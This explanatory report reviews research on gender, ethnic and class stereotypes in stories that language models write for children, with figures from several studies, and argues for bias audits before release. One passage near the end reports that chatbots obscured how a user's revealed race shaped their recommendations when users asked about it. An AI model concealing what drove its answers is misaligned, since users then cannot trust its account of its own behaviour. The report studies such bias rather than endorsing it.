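# Stereotypes in AI-Generated Stories for Children and the Case for Bias Audits Before Release

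## Story generators, child readers and the meaning of bias and audit

Parents, teachers and toy companies now use AI to write stories for children. A story generator is any product that uses a language model to write stories on request, including general chatbots, bedtime-story apps, classroom tools and talking toys. Researchers who test the underlying models keep finding stereotypes in the output. A stereotype is a generalised belief that ties a trait, role or ability to a social group, such as the belief that girls are gentle or that scientists are men. Sometimes the stories leave out a group almost entirely. When a University of Washington team had six leading models continue stories about talking animals, only 2 percent of the characters were female.

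One possible response is to require a bias audit before release. A bias audit is a structured test of a system's outputs for differences between social groups, with results reported against stated criteria. Whether to require one depends partly on what the stories contain and partly on how they affect the children who hear them, and researchers know far more about the content than about its effects.

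### How a language model writes a story

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Given the words "The wolf said that", it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the story ends. The prompt, the request that somebody types or speaks, is part of the text that the model continues.

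The way the software picks each word affects the story. Suppose the model gives "he" a probability of 80 percent at some point in the wolf story and "she" 20 percent. Software that draws at random from those probabilities will make the wolf female one time in five, while software that always takes the most likely word will never do so, even with the same model. Engineers usually leave in some randomness and control it with a setting called "temperature".

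After this first stage, a model continues text well but follows requests unreliably. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and avoid unwanted output. Typically, people or other models write sample answers or judge which of two answers is better, and the company adjusts the model towards the preferred ones. This can teach a model to keep gore out of a bedtime story, and a company can also use it to try to reduce stereotypes. But post-training data has gaps too. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) states that imbalances in the data of both stages can worsen harms to users.

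### Where children meet generated stories

The simplest way to make an AI-generated story for a child is for a parent to request one from a chatbot. In August 2025 Google introduced Gemini Storybook, a feature that turns a short description into a ten-page illustrated book with narration. Yawili (2025), in *Create personal illustrated storybooks in the Gemini app*, announced that it was available in more than 45 languages and gave sample prompts. One is for a story that explains the solar system to a five-year-old. This is an open-ended prompt, meaning that it does not specify the characters' gender, race or background, so the model fills them in. Another is for a story that teaches a seven-year-old boy about kindness, and Google's *Use Gemini to create illustrated storybooks* (2025) suggests a book for two daughters aged two and four. These prompts include details about the reader, such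 as gender, which the model may or may not use as a cue. Researchers test these two kinds of prompt separately.

Dedicated apps let parents choose from a menu instead of writing a prompt. *Suck at bedtime stories?* (Vivek, July 2026) describes Meta's experimental StoryKit, which builds a story with pictures, narration and music around a child, toy, setting or lesson that the parent selects. In schools, pupils often get a model's text through a teacher. *How Highly Active K-12 Educators Are Using AI Tools Like MagicSchool* lists a text rewriter, which adapts texts to various needs, among the most used tools on that platform for teachers. Pupils also write with models directly. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) points to Khanmigo, a tutor and writing assistant that the online school Khan Academy launched in 2023.

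According to CBS News' *Some AI toys may not be safe for kids* (2026), new AI toys use generative technology similar to ChatGPT's. Parents can skim a Storybook page before reading it aloud, but they can't check what a toy will say before their child hears it.

Good figures on the youngest children are scarce. THE Journal's *Research* (2025) reported on a US survey of 1,578 parents of children aged eight or under, in which 29 percent said their child had used AI for school-related learning. Use rises quickly after that age. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 36 percent of American nine-year-olds and nearly half of children aged 9 to 12 have used one. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey from March 2026, found that 58 percent of children aged 9 to 12 had used chatbots. The lower figure seems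 to cover only free time, which may explain the gap. In Britain, Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) reports that 56 percent of children aged 8 to 17 use AI.

Figures reported by parents may understate children's AI use. In France, 40 percent of 11- and 12-year-olds use general AI tools every week, but only 26 percent of their parents realise it, according to The News International's *French parents underestimate children's AI use, survey finds* (2026). Parents of a four-year-old presumably see more of what their child does, but the figures for children under nine still come from parents' reports.

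*AI and Parenting*, an April 2026 survey of 1,004 American parents by the Chicago children's hospital Lurie Children's, found that 81 percent had used AI for some parenting task. Health questions and meal planning were the most common uses, and storytelling was not among the top five. Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026) found that nearly half of parents had bought or considered buying an AI toy, but this figure doesn't separate those who bought one from those who only considered it. The polling firm SSRS gives that survey's sample as 1,004 parents of children up to eight. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, advises against AI toys for children aged five and under.

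In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), 62 percent of US schoolteachers said they had used AI for their work. Of those, 69 percent had used it to make study guides, quizzes or other classroom materials, or about 43 percent of all teachers. *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here’s Why* (Langreo, 2026) reports that the share of teachers using AI rose from 34 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2025. Teachers of small children use it least, at 29 percent in preschool and 42 percent in elementary school, according to *1 in 3 Pre-K Teachers Uses Generative AI at School* (Coffey, 2026). Only 18 percent of teachers get formal guidance on AI from administrators, according to *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Ash and Senseman).

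All of these numbers measure AI use in general. The closest figure for stories comes from the March survey, in which 75 percent of AI users aged 9 to 17 said they create things with it, a category that also includes images, videos, music and apps. Any estimate of how many children under nine regularly hear generated stories is still a guess.

### What kind of harm a story could do

The worry about bias in stories is representational harm, which is harm done by how a group is portrayed or left out. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, describe it as a system showing some groups in a less favourable light than others, demeaning them, or failing to recognise that they exist. Most people who hear that an algorithm is biased picture allocational harm instead, which is unfairness in handing out things such as jobs or loans, and a bedtime story does not do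 that.

An influential early map of such risks came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, finished their work in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. They sorted 21 risks into six areas:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxicity
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
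- misinformation
- malicious uses
- harms from human-computer interaction
- automation, access and environmental harms

Stereotyping belongs to the first area, alongside exclusionary norms (the team's example is a model that defines a family as a man and a woman who marry and have children), toxic language, and systems that work worse for some groups. The team marked stereotyping as a risk that researchers had already observed. The map reflects the time when it was made, though. The team left out risks that depend on a particular application, so the map has no entry for child readers. They also left out models that combine text with images, as Storybook does.

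Stereotyping can be pointwise, meaning visible in a single text, or distributional, meaning visible only across many. In the distributional case, each story is harmless on its own, but the villains are always men, or passive verbs appear more often with female names. Researchers often score characters for agency (acting, leading, achieving) and communion (caring, relating to others), and detecting a skew in either usually requires hundreds of stories.

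This is why casual tests show little about bias. A reporter at GeekWire asked Storybook for stories about a bear, a bird and a cat and got three male leads. A generator that chose a male lead half the time would still produce that result one time in eight. The University of Washington team collected 23,800 responses, enough to make chance an implausible explanation for a clear imbalance.

### Biased against whom?

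Defining bias is harder than counting it. Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on "bias" in language technology, all they could find up to May 2020, and criticised most of them for not working out what the word meant. Some 16 percent gave only a vague reason, or none, for caring about the bias they measured. About a third had no apparent moral motive and often focused on the system's accuracy instead. Others named one harm and measured another. Allocational harms were cited as a motive in 21 percent of the papers, but only four papers in the whole set proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to say which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom, and why.

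A generated story in which the princess waits in a tower while her brother fights the dragon could cause harm in three ways. A girl who hears it might conclude that adventures are for boys. A boy who hears it might then refuse to let a girl be the knight at playtime. The story might also harm girls as a group by portraying them as helpless, whether or not it changes any child. Each harm needs different evidence. Counting such princesses wouldn't establish any of the three, although it would provide a good part of the evidence for the last.

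Blodgett and colleagues lean towards that last version. They want researchers to treat representational harms as harmful in their own right, without waiting for a later effect on jobs or grades. Someone who agrees needs less evidence about children to justify acting. But the case for acting then rests on a moral judgement about portrayal, with no measured injury to persuade people who do not share that judgement.

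*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) offers a clearer way to separate outputs from harms. It borrows from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who distinguished what a speaker does in saying something from the effect of saying it. On this account, a system's output is the act and the representational harm is the effect, so a test of outputs observes only acts. Shieh and colleagues connect the two by citing psychology experiments in which particular words and names triggered stereotypes in readers' minds. This improves on the papers that Blodgett's team criticised, but the study itself analysed texts, so the effect on readers is inferred.

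### What counts as a bias audit

A bias audit differs from a benchmark and from an impact assessment. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. StereoSet, for example, measures how strongly a model prefers stereotyped statements about gender, race, religion and profession. A model can do well on it and still write stories with timid heroines, because the test doesn't include story writing. An impact assessment is a written analysis in which a company sets out whom a product could affect, how badly, and what it plans to do about it. The assessment may draw on an audit, but a company could complete it without generating any stories.

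General child-safety tests are the easiest to confuse with bias audits because they make the news. The consumer group US PIRG Education Fund tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 report. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), a $120 toy panda gave the testers a ten-point list of places to find knives at home. Carley (2026), in *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*, cites a Common Sense Media assessment that found more than a quarter of AI toy responses unsuitable for children. These testers look for individual bad answers, and one answer like the knife list is enough to fail a toy. A toy could pass every such test and still never tell a story with a heroine. To detect that, an auditor has to generate many stories under controlled prompts, compare the groups, and state beforehand how large a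 difference counts as a problem.

It also matters who runs the audit. The developer trains the model, and the deployer, which may be a company or a school, makes it available to users. Google is both for Storybook, while a toy maker that rents another firm's model is only a deployer. Weidinger and colleagues noted that a developer has trouble identifying who might be affected before anyone has chosen an application, so some checks have to be repeated once there is a product.

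A company that audits itself can see the training data, test unreleased versions and fix what it finds, but it also has an incentive to choose tests its product will pass. Shieh and colleagues remark that developers' attempts to audit themselves have covered limited contexts. A hired auditor can get similar access by contract and has some independence, but the client pays and may decide which findings to publish. Independent outsiders, such as university researchers or consumer groups, choose their own questions and publish what they like, but they lack this access. Melanie Walsh, the senior author of the animal study, said of proprietary models that "we can only poke at them from the outside". For the same reason, outsiders usually audit a product after its release. A pre-deployment audit, done before the product reaches its users, requires the company to do the work itself or give an outside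 auditor access.

### The argument as a chain

The case for requiring such audits has five links, and each depends on a different sort of evidence.

1. Generated stories carry stereotypes. Researchers can check this by generating stories and counting.
2. Stereotyped stories harm children. This is a claim about readers, and only studies of children can test it directly.
3. An audit can detect the stereotypes, including those that no single story reveals.
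4. Detection before release works better than the alternatives, such as outside testing of products already on sale or leaving the matter to parents and teachers.
5. The burden can be placed fairly among developers, deployers and the people who would otherwise have to find the problem themselves.

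## How the story changes when the model is told who the child is

Parents who ask a model for a bedtime story often reveal something about the child, such as that she is a girl or that her family is Egyptian. In the matched-prompt method, researchers test the effect of such a detail by sending the model two requests that differ only in that detail and comparing the stories. If the stories differ by more than chance would explain, the changed detail must have caused the difference, because everything else was the same.

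*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study of the company's own models, traces the method to earlier experiments such as one from 2004 on hiring. Economists sent out fictitious job applications, and those with names like Emily or Greg got callbacks 50 percent more often than those with names like Lakisha or Jamal.

*Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Persian father who asks GPT-4o for two stories and gets "The Moon and the Little Star" for his daughter and "The Brave Little Sparrow" for his son. The contrast is suggestive, but a single pair of stories proves very little because the next pair could show the opposite. Researchers therefore repeat each request and compare averages.

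A good test also varies the rest of the prompt, rather than repeating a single wording, to check that a result doesn't depend on one phrase. In one of the OpenAI team's examples, ChatGPT suggested a different mix of educational and engineering projects depending on the user's name. When the team changed "5" to "some" in the request, the difference disappeared.

### Daughters and sons in 62,873 stories

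Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Bias*, varied the child's gender and family origin on a large scale. Each prompt came from a narrator, such as a mother, an uncle or a teacher, who wanted a short bedtime story for a child whose family descends from a particular country. For every combination of 12 narrators, 35 countries and 16 models, they requested five stories for a daughter and five for a son, or 67,200 in total. (The paper uses the terms "daughter" and "son", although its printed template puts the gender before the word "child".) After they removed refusals and failed outputs, 62,873 stories remained. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and range from very small open ones to GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

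The team then counted words from published dictionaries, including one for agency and one for communion. For each category they worked out the number of matches per 1,000 words in each group of stories and took the logarithm of the ratio:

G = ln(rate in stories for sons ÷ rate in stories for daughters)

The log-rate ratio, G, is the natural logarithm of the word rate in stories for sons divided by the rate in stories for daughters. It is zero when the two rates are equal, positive when the words are more common in stories for sons, and negative when they are more common in stories for daughters. For agency the rates were 34.88 and 32.14, so G = ln(34.88 ÷ 32.14) = 0.082, or 8.5 percent more agency words for sons. The main results use an adjusted version that compares stories only within the same model, country and narrator, so that they don't depend on which stories the filter removed.

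A second measure tracks the balance between agency and communion:

Shift in balance = G for agency − G for communion = 0.082 − (−0.069) = 0.151

The ratio of agency words to communion words was about 16 percent higher in the stories for sons. The table gives the rates as word counts for a 150-word story.

| Type of word | Story for a daughter | Story for a son | Adjusted change for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
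| Agency | 4.8 words | 5.2 words | +8.5% |
| Communion | 7.4 | 6.9 | −6.7% |
| Assertiveness | 2.5 | 2.9 | +18.9% |
| Ability | 3.2 | 3.6 | +13.0% |
| Sociability | 5.7 | 4.8 | −14.4% |
| Family | 0.7 | 0.7 | −3.7% |

Each of these differences is smaller than one word per story. A boy who hears one story a night would hear about three more agency words a week than a girl would. The word counts alone could make this gap look like noise, but with this many stories it clearly isn't. The percentages describe the same data but make the gap sound more obvious than it is.

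Career words were 112 percent more common in stories for sons, the largest percentage in the paper. This figure is also the least informative, because the dictionary of career words is tiny and found only 320 matches in the whole collection, about one for every 200 stories.

### How consistent the shift is

The team left one small model out of the comparison because too few of its stories were usable. The other 15 models all had a higher ratio of agency to communion words for sons than for daughters, though for Mistral 7B the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest difference, at 0.402, which means its ratio was about 49 percent higher for sons. It was also one of the newest models in the study, so these results give no sign that the problem fades by itself as models improve.

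The single score for balance does not show that models reached the same tilt in different ways. GPT-4.1 used about as many agency words for daughters as for sons but fewer communion words for sons. Gemma 3 12B used more agency words for sons, with no detectable change in communion. Evening out GPT-4.1's stories would mean adding warmth to those for boys, while evening out Gemma's would mean adding active words to those for girls.

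The GPT-4.1 results also show why repetition matters. When the team looked at the model's five rounds of stories separately, the small difference in agency changed sign between rounds. The tilt in the overall balance was positive in all five but ranged from about 0.02 to 0.11.

When the team pooled the models, the shift went in the same direction for all 12 narrators and all 35 countries, but its size varied. Sons got about 16 percent more agency words than daughters when the prompt named Iran, while there was almost no difference when it named the Philippines. These figures describe how models respond to a country's name, not the families who live there. The narrator's gender made little difference to agency or communion, but it affected sociability. Sociability words were about 22 percent rarer for sons than for daughters when a father told the story, and about 9 percent rarer when a grandmother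 told it.

It is still unclear how the word "daughter" produces these changes inside a model. In one small Llama model, researchers could identify the child's gender from the internal activity with more than 99 percent accuracy. But when they replaced that activity with activity recorded from a request for a child of the opposite gender, the word counts did not reliably change more than they did after a random disturbance of the same size. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model uses the gender information at the places where the team intervened.

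### Do readers see what the dictionaries count?

To check whether its word counts reflected differences a reader would recognise, Muthukumarana's team had three people read 50 matched pairs of stories and judge which story in each pair had more agency, communion, ability, career emphasis and family emphasis. The readers mostly agreed, scoring between 0.76 and 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The exception was career, which came up in too few pairs to say much.

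The readers' agreement with the dictionaries was much more uneven. The correlation between human judgements and word counts was fairly strong for communion, at 0.67. It was 0.25 for agency, 0.12 for family and 0.04 for ability, and none of these three is clearly different from zero. Readers did not reliably see characters as more able when a story contained more ability words.

One likely reason is that the dictionaries count words regardless of which character they describe. A story may score high on agency because the wolf decides, attacks and wins, even if the heroine hides in a cupboard. The child in the request also may not be the hero, or even share the hero's gender. Fifty pairs is a small sample too, and the three readers were all young Sri Lankans with engineering backgrounds, so other readers might interpret the stories differently.

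The finding that stories for daughters contain more communion is fairly well supported, because readers recognise the warmth that the dictionary counts. Stories for sons do use more agency words, but this doesn't yet show that boys hear about more active heroes. The team likewise treats its large-scale results mainly as differences in language use.

The team also gave the 50 pairs to an AI judge, which they name as GPT Astra-6, because having a model do the reading would be far cheaper. Its agreement with the human readers was poor, between 0.18 and 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Eloundou and colleagues found a much higher correlation, 0.86, between GPT-4o and human raters on harmful gender stereotypes. But their raters were answering a different question, and they had deliberately chosen pairs that spanned the whole range of scores, which tends to raise a correlation.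 On stereotypes about Hispanic people, GPT-4o's correlation was only 0.34. An AI judge that works for one kind of bias may fail on another, so it needs to be checked against people each time.

Muthukumarana and colleagues state that their results do not establish psychological harm to children or show that models exaggerate the stereotypes in stories written by people. Both limits matter to the case for audits. Their conclusion mentions "gradual effects on children", but no child took part in the study. They also did not compare the models with human storytellers, so a parent who makes up stories on the spot might favour sons for adventures just as much as a model does, or more.

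### When the model knows only a name

A chatbot that remembers a user's first name may also infer the user's gender from it. Eloundou's team tested what happens when only the name changes. Of the 66 kinds of task they looked at, writing a story had the highest ratings for harmful gender stereotypes. The average rating was above 2 percent for the old GPT-3.5 Turbo and below 1 percent for the five newer models.

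GPT-4o compared pairs of stories that GPT-4o mini had written for users with female- and male-sounding names. The story for the female-sounding name was the one more likely to have a heroine in 52.7 percent of comparisons and the one with more emotion in 52.1 percent, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The effect is real but slight. The name a chatbot has stored is usually the parent's, so a mother and a father could get slightly different stories for the same child.

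### Appearance, heritage and the desert

*Biased Tales* came out a year before *Once Upon a Bias* and is better known for a larger number: attributes related to appearance were 55.26 percent more common when the child was a girl. In its very short prompts, a parent asks for a bedtime story for a daughter, a son or a child, and gives a nationality, an ethnicity, a religion or none of these. Three models wrote 5,531 stories in English. Two people listed the main character's attributes in 1,000 of them, and GPT-4o did the rest.

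That figure is not directly comparable with the 8.5 percent for agency, because it measures how a story describes its main character, while the dictionaries count every word in the story. It also starts from a low base, as physical attributes made up only about 13 percent of all the attributes in the collection. The individual words behind it are only weakly correlated with gender. "Hair" had a correlation of 0.11 with stories for daughters, and "adventurous" had one of 0.06 with stories for sons. As with agency, the pattern consists of small differences across many stories.

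The stories reflected a family's ethnic background much more clearly than the child's gender. Rooein's team trained a simple program to guess the details of the request from the story alone. It identified the correct ethnic group out of six 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent by chance. For gender, with three options, it was right 58 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent. Names probably helped, since many children in the stories for Asian families were called Mei or Ling.

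The setting also varied with the parent's ethnicity. 76 percent of the stories took place in a desert when the parent was Middle Eastern, while 74 percent took place somewhere magical when the parent was white. The main characters of stories for African-American families were often "proud" and connected to their "heritage". The team concludes that stories for non-Western children dwell on heritage, tradition and family far more than stories for Western children do.

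The comparison by country needs some care because the design gives each background 135 stories, but the published percentages for Italy, Britain and the United States are only possible if each has 720. Stories whose prompts mentioned no country seem to have been counted under those three. The figures on settings for Christian, Hindu and Muslim families are also identical to those for parents, fathers and mothers, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. These apparent errors don't affect the figures for the desert or for magical places. They would probably reduce the contrast between Western and non-Western countries rather than create it, but the exact size of that contrast is uncertain.

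*AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) gives another reason to be careful with the finding about heritage. Rettberg and Wigers asked GPT-4o mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries, requesting, for example, a 1,500-word "Norwegian story". Stories for nearly every country, including the United States, had the same plot, in which somebody lives in or returns to a small town, finds that people have lost touch with their traditions, and puts things right by organising a community event. The national details were mostly decoration, such as fjords for Norway and olive trees for both Israel and Palestine.

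These stories came from a single model and weren't written for children, so they can't overturn what Rooein's team found. But they suggest that part of the emphasis on tradition appears whenever a prompt names any nationality. Researchers who compare only non-Western families with each other, or who never look at American stories, could mistake this general effect for a stereotype about foreigners. Rooein and colleagues included Western families, so the contrast they found is still some evidence of stereotyping.

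### The same test in eight languages

Most of this evidence is in English, while Storybook works in dozens of languages. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Swahili. Its 2,916 prompts cover every combination of 27 nationalities, six religious backgrounds, two social classes, three parent roles and three options for the child. Three small open models each generated five stories per prompt in every language, 349,920 in total.

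The two larger models, which have about 8 billion parameters each, used communal words more often for girls in all the languages. This fits the communion result from *Once Upon a Bias*, which was the one that human readers confirmed. The words used more often for boys varied by model and language. Qwen 3 used more words about intellect for boys, especially in Arabic and Russian, while Llama 3.1 used more words about agency, most of all in Japanese and Spanish.

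Llama 3.1's overall pattern of bias in English had little in common with its pattern in several other languages, and in some cases was reversed. Qwen 3's patterns were similar in most languages. An English test would therefore have been a decent guide to Qwen 3 but a poor guide to Llama 3.1, and nobody could have known this without running the test in other languages.

Only 49 percent of the stories meant to be in Swahili passed an automatic check that they were in that language, and for Llama 3.1 the figure was 31 percent. A Swahili-speaking family using these models might get a story it can't read, which is a more basic problem than stereotypes.

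The smallest model had bias scores close to zero. Ouyang's team attributes this to the model's limited vocabulary and generic plots, which left little room for boys and girls to differ. A low score may therefore reflect poor writing rather than equal treatment of children.

The study also varied social class, which most of the others didn't. In the Qwen 3 stories, words like "market" and "diligent" were typical of working-class families, and "creative" of wealthy ones. Like *Biased Tales*, the study used a model for much of the reading. Two human checkers found at least partial support in the text for about 86 percent of the traits the model extracted, although they used translation tools for languages they didn't speak.

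### Lessons and feedback

Stories in school often come with a lesson, and teaching tools may have more information about a pupil than a bedtime app does. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) told models they were teaching, for example, a low-income or a Hispanic student. In one test, the model chose among ready-made explanations of a topic at different levels of difficulty. In the other, it wrote its own explanation, and the team estimated the text's grade level.

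Income and disability made the most difference and gender and race the least, although most of the research on stories has been about gender. Weissburg's scores are standardised, so they show which groups a model separates most but not how many school grades apart they are. To explain exchange rates, GPT-4o told the low-income student about swapping apples for oranges, but assumed the high-income student might be involved in international business. It explained plumbing to a Christian student as a way to look after God's gift of clean water. The models also often answered the Hispanic student in Spanish, though the request was in English.

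The bias sometimes contradicted the stereotype. GPT-4o gave physically disabled students harder texts than able-bodied ones when it chose among existing texts, but easier ones when it wrote its own. Testing how a model selects stories therefore can't replace testing how it writes them. Weissburg and colleagues count both biases as harmful, since a text that is too hard can hold a student back as much as one that is too easy.

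Pupils who write their own stories may also get feedback from a model. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) gave four models the same 600 essays by eighth-graders and changed only the description of the student. When the description said that the student was still learning English, the models commented more on spelling and grammar and less on arguments and evidence. Essays attributed to Black, Hispanic, Asian or female students got more praise and less criticism. The word "love" appeared mostly in feedback to students described as girls, as when a model said it loved a student's confidence. One model told a student described as a girl how community service could benefit "girls like us".

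These were persuasive essays, so the result may not carry over exactly to stories, but it shows how tailoring can harm a child while sounding kind. A girl who is told only that her work is wonderful has less information to help her revise it. When Tan's team gave the models only a student's name instead of a description, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

### When tailoring helps and when it narrows

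It can still be right to tailor a story to the child. A Muslim mother who mentions her religion may well want the story to include a family that celebrates Eid, and a generator that ignored this would be less useful to her. Weissburg's team points to research in which students, especially those from marginalised groups, did better when they had a teacher they could relate to. A character they can relate to might help children in a similar way.

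Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, make the general case that fairness sometimes requires treating groups differently. One of their examples is the American military draft, which applies to men and not to women, so a model that gives both the same answer about it is wrong. They tested ten models on 16,000 questions and found that existing ways of reducing bias can backfire on such questions. As an explanation, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models may be able to detect the relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it's easier. Results improved when the researchers made models identify which differences matter before deciding what to do about them.

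The same order of questions works for stories, although neither study tested them. One question is what a detail in the request reveals about what the child would enjoy. Muthukumarana's team starts by observing that the word "daughter" doesn't indicate whether a girl likes astronomy or looking after animals. Their principle is that, when the request doesn't mention interests, changing the child's gender should not systematically restrict the abilities, activities and roles on offer. Nationality is different, because a parent who says that the family is Egyptian probably has a reason for saying so, and may want some pyramids in the story.

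The findings on gender are easier to criticise than the findings on heritage, even though the heritage effects look bigger, because nobody who types "my son" is asking for fewer sociable characters. The best-supported result in *Once Upon a Bias* is that boys get less warmth, although discussions of stereotypes in stories usually focus on passive girls.

Even tailoring that a parent wants can narrow what a child hears if it crowds out everything else. In *Biased Tales*, 61 percent of the stories for Egyptian families took place in a desert, although nearly all Egyptians live along the Nile. One desert story is fine, but a child who hears one three nights out of five misses the forests, cities and magic kingdoms that other children get. Accurate settings can also be overused. Tajikistan is mountainous, but 99 percent of the stories for Tajik families took place in the mountains, and a Tajik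 child might also like stories about the sea.

An audit should therefore measure how much the stories vary over many requests. Rooein's team tried this by measuring how similar the stories within each nationality were. Stories for Italian families varied the most and those for Sri Lankan families the least, with a gap of 17 percent. If the comparison included the stray stories that seem to have ended up under Italy, they would make the Italian stories look more varied than they are. Measuring variety still suits the question better than checking whether two groups of stories contain the same words, because stories can be equal when they are all equally dull, as happened with the smallest model in Ouyang's study.

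Parents could describe the child's interests to give the model a better basis for the story than gender. This would probably help, but it may not be enough. Weissburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which bias persisted even when a model had a richer description of the person. For example, a girl who likes space might still get a story about a gentler astronaut than a boy would.

It would also help if a generator told parents which details had shaped the story. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) found that when users revealed their race, on purpose or through indirect hints, it influenced the recommendations chatbots gave them, and the chatbots obscured this when users asked about it. A parent who typed "daughter" can delete the word and try again, but it is much harder to remove a hint they didn't mean to give.

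## Who appears, and in what role, when the prompt leaves identity open

An open-ended prompt, such as a request for a story about a doctor and a sick boy, leaves the model to choose the doctor's gender, race and name. If it makes the same choices for thousands of families, children hear a pattern that no parent requested.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) calls prompts that leave gender open "gender-assumed" and prompts that specify it "gender-given". Gender-assumed prompts are harder to evaluate than requests for a daughter or a son, because there is no second prompt to compare with. Researchers need to compare the results with something else, such as published novels, the census, or the other characters in the same story.

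### GPT-3 and the novels

In *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, Lucy and Bamman (2021) took sentences from 402 contemporary English-language novels. Each sentence mentioned a main character but did not contain "he" or "she". They had GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, continue each sentence five times, and compared the results with the passage that follows the same sentence in the novel.

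Both the novels and GPT-3's stories had more male than female characters. In GPT-3's stories, women and girls appeared more in connection with family, feelings and looks, and men and boys with politics, war and crime. The novels showed similar differences, with a correlation of 0.84 between the two sets. GPT-3 was therefore about as stereotyped as the fiction people were already reading. This weakens any claim that this model made things worse, though it doesn't reflect well on GPT-3.

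The same prompt sometimes led to a man in one story and a woman in another. Lucy and Bamman paired up 7,334 such stories and found that differences in intellect disappeared, but differences in topic, appearance and power remained, so the prompts alone can't explain the differences that remained. Even when the prompt showed the character doing something powerful, women in the resulting stories scored lower on power than the average man did across all the stories.

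*Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of animal stories, observes that short stories have become a common test for bias, even in research unrelated to fiction.

### Star students and struggling students

Shieh and colleagues studied stories about everyday situations rather than novels. In late 2023 they collected 500,000 stories of up to 100 words from five models: ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Their 50 scenarios came from classrooms, workplaces and relationships, and each had two versions. In one, no character has power over another, as when a single student does well in a subject. In the other, one character has more power, as when a star student mentors a struggling one or a doctor treats a patient.

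The stories rarely state a character's race, so the team inferred it from first names, using the records of 27 million Florida voters who had stated their own race. In those records, 72.3 percent of people called Maria are Latino, so each Maria in a story counts as 0.723 of a Latino character, and the team divided the rest among the other groups. This avoids assigning every name to a single group. The method works better for large collections than for a single character, since someone named Joy could belong to any group, and the shares in Florida may not hold elsewhere. The voter records have no category for people of Middle Eastern or Pacific Islander descent, so the team relied on names from Wikipedia for those groups.

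The first of their two main measures is the representation ratio:

Representation ratio = group's share of characters ÷ group's share of the population

A ratio of 1 means that a group's share of characters in the stories equals its share of the country's population. In PaLM 2's relationship stories, 84.1 percent of characters were White, compared with 59.3 percent in the census figure the team cites, a ratio of about 1.42. Across models, the median ratio for White characters was between 1.25 and 1.34, depending on the setting. For the other racial groups, the medians ranged from 0.22 to 0.66. Female characters were slightly over-represented, with a ratio of 1.07.

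The census is only one possible target. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) suggests two others for gender: equal shares, or the shares found in people's own work, such as a large collection of sitcoms. A model whose characters are 60 percent male fails if the target is equal shares, but it may pass if the target is a collection of novels in which men outnumber women. For a multilingual product like Gemini Storybook, it isn't obvious whose census to use. An auditor has to defend the target as a value judgement, because statistics can't determine which target is right.

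The second measure is about roles, and it needs no census:

Subordination ratio = group's share of subordinate roles ÷ group's share of dominant roles

Every mentoring story has one star and one struggling student, so for a single name it is enough to divide the two counts. Maria was the struggling student 13,580 times and the star 364 times:

13,580 ÷ 364 ≈ 37

The table gives the same calculation for other names in the classroom stories, with all five models combined.

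| Name | Group most associated with it | Star student | Struggling student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | Latino | 364 | 13,580 | 37 |
| Juan | Latino | 12 | 2,213 | 184 |
| Jamal | Black | 40 | 211 | 5.3 |
| Ahmed | Middle Eastern or North African | 0 | 134 | undefined |
| Sarah | White | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.54 |
| John | White | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.57 |
| Priya | Asian | 52 | 21 | 0.40 |
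| Amari | Black | 1,251 | 2 | 0.002 |

In the 75,000 mentoring stories (1,000 for each of 15 school subjects from each of five models), about 18 percent of the struggling students were called Maria, compared with only 0.5 percent of the stars. The models used very few names, and the result for Latina girls depends heavily on this one.

The preprint's abstract says that people from minority groups are "hundreds to thousands of times" more likely to meet subordinate portrayals of themselves than representative or empowering ones. The direction of these results is beyond doubt, but the largest ratios have tiny denominators, so a figure like "a thousand times" depends on one or two stories. The conference version of the study (Shieh and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 2.0 made Juan a struggling student 1,380 times and a star once. One more story with Juan as the star would have cut the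 ratio from 1,380 to 690. Ahmed was never the star, so his ratio can't be calculated without a statistical adjustment.

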